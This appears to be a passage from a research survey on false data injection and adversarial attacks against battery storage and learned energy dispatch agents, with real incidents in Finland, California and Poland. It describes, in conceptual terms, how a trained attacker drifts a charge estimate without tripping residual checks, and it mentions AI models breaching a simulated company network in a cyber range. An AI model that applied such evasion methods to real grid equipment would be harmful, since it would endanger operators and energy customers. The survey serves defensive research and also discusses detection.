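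Errors in the field can be just as large. In Modern Power Systems' *SOC errors in LFP batteries*, the analytics company ACCURE reports errors of up to 15% in either direction across more than 100 commercial sites, with outliers above 40%. ACCURE sells software that corrects these errors, so it benefits from reporting large ones. But a Stanford Sustainability Accelerator project page, *Fast and accurate state-of-charge estimation for lithium iron phosphate batteries*, also reports real-world errors of up to 30%. At a 75 MW battery in Texas, ACCURE found that a wrong charge reading left 3.8 MWh unsold while the price peaked at $267 per MWh, which cost the owner about $1,000.

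### A slow attack on the charge estimate

Xiao and colleagues simulated an islanded microgrid with a 4.5 MW solar farm and a 3 MW, 12 MWh battery. The attacker uses a learned agent against a conventional system, in which a Kalman filter estimates the battery's charge and an ordinary energy management system schedules the battery. The results therefore show how far an attacker can move the charge estimate that a learned dispatch agent would also use, but not how such an agent would react.

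The attacker injects false data into the link between the battery site and a remote control centre, and can alter the voltage, current and charge that the battery reports, but no other measurement on the network. Xiao and colleagues also make the strong assumption that the attacker has 18 days of past readings and knows both the network model and the filter's settings. An older attack by Zhuang and Liang moved a charge estimate by 17% without triggering the residual test, according to *False Data Injection Threats in Active Distribution Systems* (2021), a survey. However, Xiao and colleagues note that this attack also had to alter measurements elsewhere on the network.

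The control centre checks that every reading is within its normal range, computes the residual to see whether the readings fit the network model, and compares the reported charge with its own calculation from voltage and current. The attacker trained an agent on past data, rewarding it for raising the apparent charge and penalising it heavily for triggering any of these checks. The agent learned to add small errors that built up over many hours.

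In real-time tests on two simulated days, the error reached 8 percentage points after 9 hours, 15 after 23 hours and 18 after 30 hours. When the researchers set a target of 30 points, the agent reached 26 in 24 hours. The attacks raised the median residual from 0.062 to between 0.072 and 0.081, but none triggered the residual test's alarm.

The energy management system is meant to keep this battery's charge between 20% and 90%. When the 30-hour attack ended at eight in the morning, the system read a charge of about 21%, but the true charge was 3.2%, a difference of 2.1 MWh. In three of the attacks with a set target, the true charge fell to around zero before the attack ended. This battery sets the voltage and frequency for the whole site, so Xiao and colleagues conclude that the microgrid would shut down.

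They add that operators might blame the low charge on an ageing battery, which would let the attacker try again. This is plausible because an operator used to field errors of 15% may not find an error of 18% suspicious.

The higher median residual suggests a way to detect the attack. Brien, Rao and Trevizan, in *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Battery Stacks*, combine an improved Kalman filter with a cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations instead of judging each reading alone. A simple version is

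S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + r(t) − k)

Here r(t) is the residual and k is set slightly above its normal average. Residuals that are usually a little too high push S up until it crosses a threshold, even if no single reading would raise an alarm. Xiao and colleagues did not test their attack against such a check, and an attacker could also train the attack to evade it.

Other researchers have also used a learned agent as the attacker. Selim, Mo and Pota (2025) trained one to disturb Kalman-filter estimates with changes of millivolts and milliamperes. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning Reveals Stealthy Risks in Battery Health Estimation* (2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes a similar attack on estimates of how much a battery has aged.

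### Extra cycling

A scheduler that receives false inputs can wear out a battery by charging and discharging it more than necessary. One can roughly estimate the cost by assuming that a battery can store and release a fixed total amount of energy before it needs replacing.

Take the 21 kWh household battery that Salaorni and colleagues priced at €3,000. Suppose it makes one full cycle a day, which means 42 kWh of throughput, and lasts 15.9 years. That is the longer of two lifetimes that *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resilient and Battery-Aware Microgrid Control* (2026) estimated for a microgrid battery under different controllers. Then

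lifetime throughput = 42 × 365 × 15.9 ≈ 244,000 kWh

wear cost = €3,000 / 244,000 kWh ≈ 1.2 cents per kWh

If an attack adds 10 kWh of throughput a day, the battery lasts about 12.8 years, three years less than it otherwise would. The extra wear costs about €45 a year, so a one-month attack would cost less than €4. Wear therefore matters only if the attack goes unnoticed for a long time. This estimate overstates the lost life because batteries age even when idle.

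Small increases would be hard to notice. The other controller's battery lasted 15.1 years, and under the same rule that difference corresponds to only about 2 kWh a day.

An attack that forces extra cycling can add more wear to a battery that is normally used little. The Rockhampton battery's wear charge is AUD 398 a year at one Australian cent per kilowatt-hour, which implies fewer than ten full cycles a year. An attack that forced one full cycle a day would add about 10,600 kWh of throughput each day, which the battery could manage in 20 hours at its rated 530 kW. The extra wear would cost AUD 106 a day, or almost AUD 39,000 a year, which is a fifth of the site's operating surplus.

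Throughput is a crude measure because deep cycles usually do more damage than shallow ones. The wear formula in *Adversarially Robust Reinforcement Learning for Energy Management in Microgrids with Voltage Regulation*, the study by Domínguez and colleagues, accounts for this. Leaving out a factor for the battery's present health, it is roughly

wear in one step = α · |change in charge|^β + μ · exp(κ · |average charge − 0.5|)

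The four Greek letters are positive constants that depend on the battery. If β were 2, a step that changed the charge by 40 percentage points would cause 16 times as much cycling wear as a 10-point step but move only four times as much energy.

### Long periods very full or very empty

The second term of the formula covers ageing that occurs without cycling. It grows as the charge moves away from 50%. If κ were 3, the term would be almost four times as large for a battery held at 95% as for one held at 50%.

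The attack Neal and colleagues found on a conventional controller would cause this kind of ageing, because it left the battery nearly full. A wear charge based on throughput, such as the one at Rockhampton, would record less wear than usual, because the battery was hardly charging or discharging.

The timed attack instead drained its battery to a true charge of 3%, far below the operator's minimum of 20%. The cells may still tolerate this, because operators set their working range well inside the cells' limits, partly to slow ageing and partly to keep a reserve.

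### Operation outside safe limits

Overcharging or over-discharging a cell can damage it permanently and, in the worst case, start a fire. The battery management system guards against this by measuring cell voltages, current and temperature and disconnecting the battery if any of them goes out of range. For the iron phosphate cells that Gao and Onori tested, the voltage limits are 2.0 V and 3.65 V.

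These cut-offs act on voltage, so they don't need an accurate charge estimate. The voltage curve is flat in the middle but steep at both ends. Shi and colleagues found the steepest slopes below about 9% charge and above about 98%. Voltage is therefore a good warning that a battery is almost empty or almost full, even though it is a poor guide to whether the charge is 50% or 70%.

Suppose an attacker changes the dispatch agent's input so that an empty battery appears 30% full. The agent orders the battery to discharge, but the management system uses the cell sensors, which the attack did not affect, and disconnects the battery when the cell voltages fall to 2.0 V. A grid-connected site then pays for replacement power, and an islanded one may have a blackout, but the cells stay within their limits.

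The protection permits any amount of cycling between the cut-offs and does not stop a battery from sitting at 99% for months. It can also fail, or an attacker may gain access to the battery's own signals. *Exploring Adversarial Threat Models in Cyber Physical Battery Systems* (2024) simulates an attacker who overcharges and over-discharges a battery by altering its current and voltage signals. In *Koopman Operator-based Detection-Isolation of Cyberattack* (2024), the simulated attacker overcharges a vehicle battery by raising its charging current for 15 minutes. The overcharge was visible in the battery's voltage, so a working cut-off should have ended it. The detector proposed in the study raised an alarm within a second. Both attacks require much deeper access than falsifying a number that a dispatch agent reads.

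### What attacks on learned agents have measured

No published attack on a learned dispatch agent appears to have measured battery wear or recorded a cell outside its safe limits. Battery misuse by these agents has only been inferred from charge reversal, which Broda-Milian and colleagues measured in up to 95.7% of hours.

An attack does not necessarily increase battery wear. In the earlier trading example, the correct and reversed schedules both move 2 MWh, so the reversal adds no throughput. Wear increases if the attack makes the battery alternate between charging and discharging more often. If the false commands only charge or only discharge the battery for hours, it fills up or runs empty and stays there. An attack can also reduce cycling, as when Gunn and colleagues poisoned a pricing agent and customers used their batteries less.

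Some simulations cannot record a breach of the battery's charge limits. Domínguez and colleagues' battery model clips the charge to its permitted range at every step, so no command can overcharge the battery. They include wear in the agent's cost, but their measures of physical harm cover only voltages. Su found that false charge readings hardly affected a network, but this also leaves open whether they increased battery wear.

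The nearest direct evidence comes from a vehicle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*, attacked an agent that manages an electric delivery van with a small engine for recharging. The agent adjusts the expected length of the trip, and the engine starts when the charge falls below

reference charge = 100% × (1 − 0.9 × distance driven / expected trip length)

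After 40 miles, the reference is 28% if the expected trip is 50 miles and 40% if it is 60 miles. A longer expected trip therefore makes the engine start earlier.

On a recorded 50-mile trip, the van needed some engine power near the end to keep the battery above its 10% reserve. With a perturbation budget of only 0.02, the attacked agent shortened the expected trip when it should have lengthened it, and the battery fell below the reserve. On a 40-mile trip that needed no fuel, another attack made the engine burn 2.65 litres. The first attack breached an operating limit, but only in simulation, and the 10% reserve is a target set for the delivery fleet, well above the charge level at which cells suffer damage.

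Researchers could use existing simulation methods to measure how much wear an attack adds to a microgrid battery. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates cycling wear after each simulation from the complete record of the battery's charge. Running the same calculation with and without an attack on the agent would give the extra wear. Researchers could also count how often the simulator clipped a command, which would show how often the agent's commands exceeded the battery's safe limits.

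## Evidence from systems in operation and from real incidents

All the attacks on learned agents described so far took place in simulation. The nearest evidence from real equipment comes from ordinary data errors, which can mislead a controller just as falsified readings do, and from intruders who attacked energy sites by other means.

### Learned agents on real equipment

*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) found few published trials of learned energy controllers outside simulation. In one, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an agent ran heating, air conditioning and a battery for three weeks and cut costs by up to 39.6%. In another, an agent coordinated eight residential buildings for four weeks, while a conventional controller shared out the power and overrode any command that would have made the rooms uncomfortable. Developers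 had first trained almost all the agents in the published trials in a simulator. Ruddick and colleagues point out that this training does not guarantee safe commands in every situation.

Commercial announcements are harder to interpret. The Energyst's *GridBeyond launches commercial optimisation of 29.7MW battery portfolio* reports that GridBeyond now runs three Texas batteries with "AI-driven optimisation". That phrase could equally mean a learned dispatch agent or a conventional optimiser with a neural forecaster.

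Recent research suggests that learned dispatch is still hard to deploy. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026) compares controllers over a year at a real commercial site with solar panels and a battery. It presents model predictive control as practical to deploy, even with a forecast that assumes each day will repeat the last. It lists difficulties with what the learned agent can observe, how to design its reward and how much data it needs. *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage* (2026) adds that studies of battery-trading agents mostly use simplified battery models and test conditions that resemble the training data.

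### Four houses in Belgium

Ruddick and colleagues gave a learned agent direct control of real batteries. They built four copies of a household's electrical circuit, each with a battery, solar panels and a grid connection, and used electric heaters to imitate the household's demand and a charging car. Every 15 minutes, a controller set the car's charging power and the battery's power. They compared the agent with a model predictive controller, a decision tree and a set of fixed rules. The four controllers swapped circuits every day, over 48 usable days between April and June 2024.

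A safety layer checked all four controllers' commands every five seconds. It looked for the smallest correction that satisfied

−9.2 kW ≤ load + car charging − solar output − battery output ≤ 9.2 kW

where battery output is negative when the battery charges. If a command was too far from anything permissible, the layer switched the battery to a simple rule that minimises exchange with the grid.

The agent's bill was 25.5% higher than the other three controllers' bills, which were within 0.6% of one another. It had only 12 days in each house and was still learning, so it deliberately tried actions that might turn out badly. This cost an extra €10.80 per house, or 90 cents a day.

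The agent also imported 54% more energy than the other controllers' average and exported more than three times as much. Much of the extra energy must have gone into the battery and back to the grid, as it probably did under the targeted attack in CityLearn. The bill rose by much less than the imports, which supports the earlier doubt about measuring harm by imports alone.

### What the safety layer missed

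Even with the safety layer, the agent drew 593.9 Wh above the grid limit over the trial. The fixed rules exceeded it by 408.4 Wh and the decision tree by only 27.1 Wh. The agent's excess was about 0.06% of the energy it imported.

Many of the violations occurred because the batteries had less usable energy than the software assumed. Two batteries stopped discharging at 5% charge. Another did not resume discharging below 10% until it had recharged. The researchers could not find these rules in the manufacturers' documents. The safety layer therefore assumed battery power that was unavailable, and the house drew the difference from the grid.

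An attacker who raised the charge reading would cause the same effect. In Su's simulated network, false charge readings barely affected voltages, but the Belgian trial shows that a wrong assumption about a nearly empty battery can lead to a breach of a limit other than voltage.

The layer also ignored reactive power, which adds to the current in a wire. After the load had been too high for too long, the main circuit breaker of one house tripped. This protected the wiring but cut off the house's power, and the researchers lost two days of results. They then lowered the limit to about 8.7 kW of real power. That is only 5% less than before, so other errors had probably contributed to the overload.

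False meter readings could mislead the layer in the same way, because it uses the same measurements as the agent. Suppose the household load is 3 kW after dark, and the agent sets the battery to charge at 4 kW and the car at 7.4 kW. The total is 14.4 kW, so the layer should cut 5.2 kW to bring it down to 9.2 kW. If an attacker lowers the load reading to 1 kW, the layer cuts only 3.2 kW, and the house draws 11.2 kW.

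Nobody attacked the Belgian houses, but the same equipment could be used to test an attack on real hardware. Researchers could send false readings first to the agent alone and then to both the agent and the safety layer. The difference between the two tests in energy drawn above the limit would show how much the protection depends on the safety layer having its own sensors.

### Two data errors with different effects

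The conventional controllers in the trial also received wrong data. A grid meter failed for 20 hours, and the software that collected the previous day's solar readings then returned them in the wrong order. The forecaster predicted 300 to 400 W of solar power at midnight, which led the model predictive controller to charge the car too fast and set a new demand peak, which the tariff penalises. That day cost €2.20 more than in a simulation without the error.

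The other error was numerically much larger but barely changed performance. During one charging session, the decision tree received a value for the car's state of charge that was 100 times too low, so a half-full car would have appeared to be at 0.5%. This may have had little effect because the trees used few of their inputs. The tree for the first house, for example, set the car's charging power from the house battery's charge and the time of day.

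When Ruddick and colleagues reproduced the solar error and two programming faults in their simulation of the model predictive controller, its bill rose 4.6%, from €157.80 to €165.00. The researchers write that they would have had difficulty noticing these errors without a simulation for comparison, which a household would not normally have.

### A mistaken bid in Finland

On 23 November 2023, the trader Kinect Energy offered to sell 5,787 MW of electricity in Finland throughout the next day at −€500 per MWh, in effect paying buyers to take it. The offer equalled about half of the country's expected generation. The company blamed an internal system error, according to Energy Connects' *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* (2023). The Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023), a note from the Finnish delegation, states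 that the power exchanges refused to correct the offer. The price stayed at −€500 for ten hours, although the weather was freezing and the wind only average.

Unlike prices from a false feed, the prices in this event applied to customers' bills. Customers in Finland on exchange prices earned money by using electricity, so charging a battery at full power was the right choice for its owner. Comparing the price with a second source would not have revealed the error, because the exchange had officially set the price.

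Up to one in five Finnish consumers pay exchange prices, according to The Star's *Trader error leads to some Finnish consumers receiving free power* (2023). Even after taxes and distribution fees, they received more than €0.40 for every kilowatt-hour they used. Haakana, Haapaniemi and colleagues (2024) found in *Effects of negative spot market prices on electricity distribution network loading* that consumption rose considerably, mainly in these households. Fuses melted at many customers' connections, and some melted in the network itself. Price-responsive behaviour therefore overloaded real equipment, as in the simulations of false price signals. Some of that response was presumably manual, since people had an evening's notice.

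The national grid stayed in balance. The greatest danger was that power stations would shut down to avoid paying to deliver electricity, which would have left a large shortage. The evening before, Fingrid, the national grid operator, asked consumers to behave as on a normal Friday (*Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices and no price steer*, 2023). It also called on producers to resume production through the intraday market, where companies trade electricity shortly before delivery. They did so, and Kinect bought replacement power there at about €70 to €80 per MWh.

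At four o'clock the next afternoon, Fingrid's *Electricity market disruption over, production and consumption in balance* (2023) reported that consumption was slightly above normal. Fingrid expected it to rise much more that evening, without any particular effect on the power system.

The financial loss was far larger than the physical damage. If the exchange accepted the whole offer, Kinect had to pay €500 for each megawatt-hour and then buy it for about €75. Over the ten hours, that comes to

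5,787 × 10 × (500 + 75) ≈ €33 million

Finland's experience probably understates the danger of a secret price attack in one respect, because everyone knew about the error in advance. If somebody falsified the price feed to thousands of batteries, Fingrid would see demand rise without a matching change in the market price. But the attack would have to reach those batteries, while the mistaken bid changed the price for the whole country.

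*Hintajousto loppuraportti* (2024), a Finnish study of price-responsive customers, gives some sense of the ordinary risk. It found that customers who respond to prices at the same time can raise network load above earlier levels and make voltages vary more. The study rated these effects as moderate for today's customers but expected them to grow with more electric cars.

### Batteries without the planned charge

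California's grid operator, CAISO, schedules batteries with conventional optimisation, and the planned charge can often be wrong even without an attack. Battery capacity in its area grew from about 500 MW in 2020 to 13,000 MW in December 2024, according to CAISO's *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025). When owners bid for the next day, they can submit a forecast of how full each battery will be at the start of that day.

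Alderete's *Performance of batteries in CAISO during the 2022 heat wave* reports that that forecast can be very different from the battery's actual charge. Part of the difference comes from regulation, a service in which batteries follow new instructions every four seconds to keep the grid in balance. Each instruction moves a little energy, and these movements can add up and take the battery's charge away from its plan.

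A battery can sell its energy too early even when its charge reading is correct. On 6 September 2022, when California's demand reached a record 52,061 MW, batteries discharged prematurely, which kept their maximum charge below that of neighbouring days. According to CAISO's market monitor, this can happen because the real-time software looks at most two hours ahead, so high prices early in the day can lead it to sell energy that the grid will need more in the evening. An attacker could try to cause the same result by raising the early prices. California avoided rotating blackouts on 6 September, partly because of its batteries.

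The monitor still finds that some batteries the grid relies on for spare capacity cannot deliver it through several consecutive hours of tight supply. It attributes this to short discharge times, the limits of the software's battery model and how owners bid. It does not name faulty charge sensors as a cause. CalCCA, an association of local electricity buyers, asked CAISO in its *Comments on Issue paper and Straw Proposal and May 9 working group* (2025) to examine its definition of state of charge, so that the figure would represent what a battery can actually do.

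A battery that has sold energy it does not have must buy it back at the real-time price, but its owner does not always bear the expense. Energy-Storage.news' *CAISO monitoring for 'detrimental market behaviour' in BESS Bid Cost Recovery process* quotes the market monitor's finding that compensation rules remove the owner's exposure to that price. Batteries received $17.9 million under these rules in the real-time market in 2024, for all causes. The rules also give owners less reason to correct a charge forecast that is too high.

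Falsified charge readings could matter more than accidental errors if they affected many batteries at once, because accidental errors would partly cancel out. California's batteries can store about 47,300 MWh, so overstating the charge of all of them by five percentage points would leave the grid short by 2,365 MWh. Over four evening hours, this is about 590 MW, or 1% of the record demand. But an attacker would need access to most of the state's batteries, which have many owners.

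### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during a period of frost and snowstorms, attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, compares the campaign to arson. The attackers entered through remote-access equipment that did not require multi-factor authentication, and many devices inside still had their default passwords.

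The attackers installed corrupted software on remote-control units, deleted files and reset communication devices. Grid operators could no longer monitor the sites or control them remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had enough access that they might have interrupted generation. Even the loss of all 30 sites would not have destabilised the national grid.

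In CERT Polska's account of the damage at these sites, the attackers stopped the flow of data and did not try to falsify it. For a learned agent, however, missing data can turn into false data. In the Belgian trial, a meter failure led the forecaster to predict solar power at midnight. A site that uses an agent therefore needs a rule for what to do when readings stop, such as handing control to a fixed schedule.

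In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed another attack from the same day, on a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intruder's route from a wind farm to the plant through a private mobile network that a grid operator used. The intruder explored the plant's systems for a week, then stopped several industrial controllers and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Staff restored the controllers from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

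These attacks show what capable intruders did once they controlled energy equipment, although none of the targets was a learned dispatch agent.

### Direct commands or false inputs

The Polish attacks support the view that an intruder with write access would not bother to feed an agent false readings. A stop command works immediately and requires no knowledge of the agent's policy. A false reading may not change the agent's command, and even a changed command may do no harm. An intruder who can order a battery to discharge gains little by sending the agent a false reading that the battery is full.

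Many false inputs require no control over the site. An attacker can falsify a weather forecast at the service that supplies it, and a participant in a charging scheme can misreport data about its own battery. One company with ordinary market access caused the Finnish price collapse by accident, and the Finnish delegation warned that someone with malicious intent could exploit the same weakness.

This advantage will shrink if breaking into networks becomes easier. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) that two OpenAI models compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. However, the models' safeguards were disabled, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

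False inputs may also be mistaken for ordinary faults. Faults in the Belgian controller raised the bill by a few euros, and even its builders struggled to find them.

Direct commands can also look like mistakes at first. Maintenance was under way at the smaller Polish plant, so its staff first blamed a contractor for the shutdown and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. Reconstructing what had happened took more than three months, partly because the intruder had destroyed evidence and the recovery work had erased the controllers' logs.

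A falsified price or forecast could leave even less evidence at the site. The agent would issue the harmful command itself through its usual connection, so it would appear in the logs to be working normally. An investigator would have to compare the recorded inputs with an independent record of the true values to find the cause.
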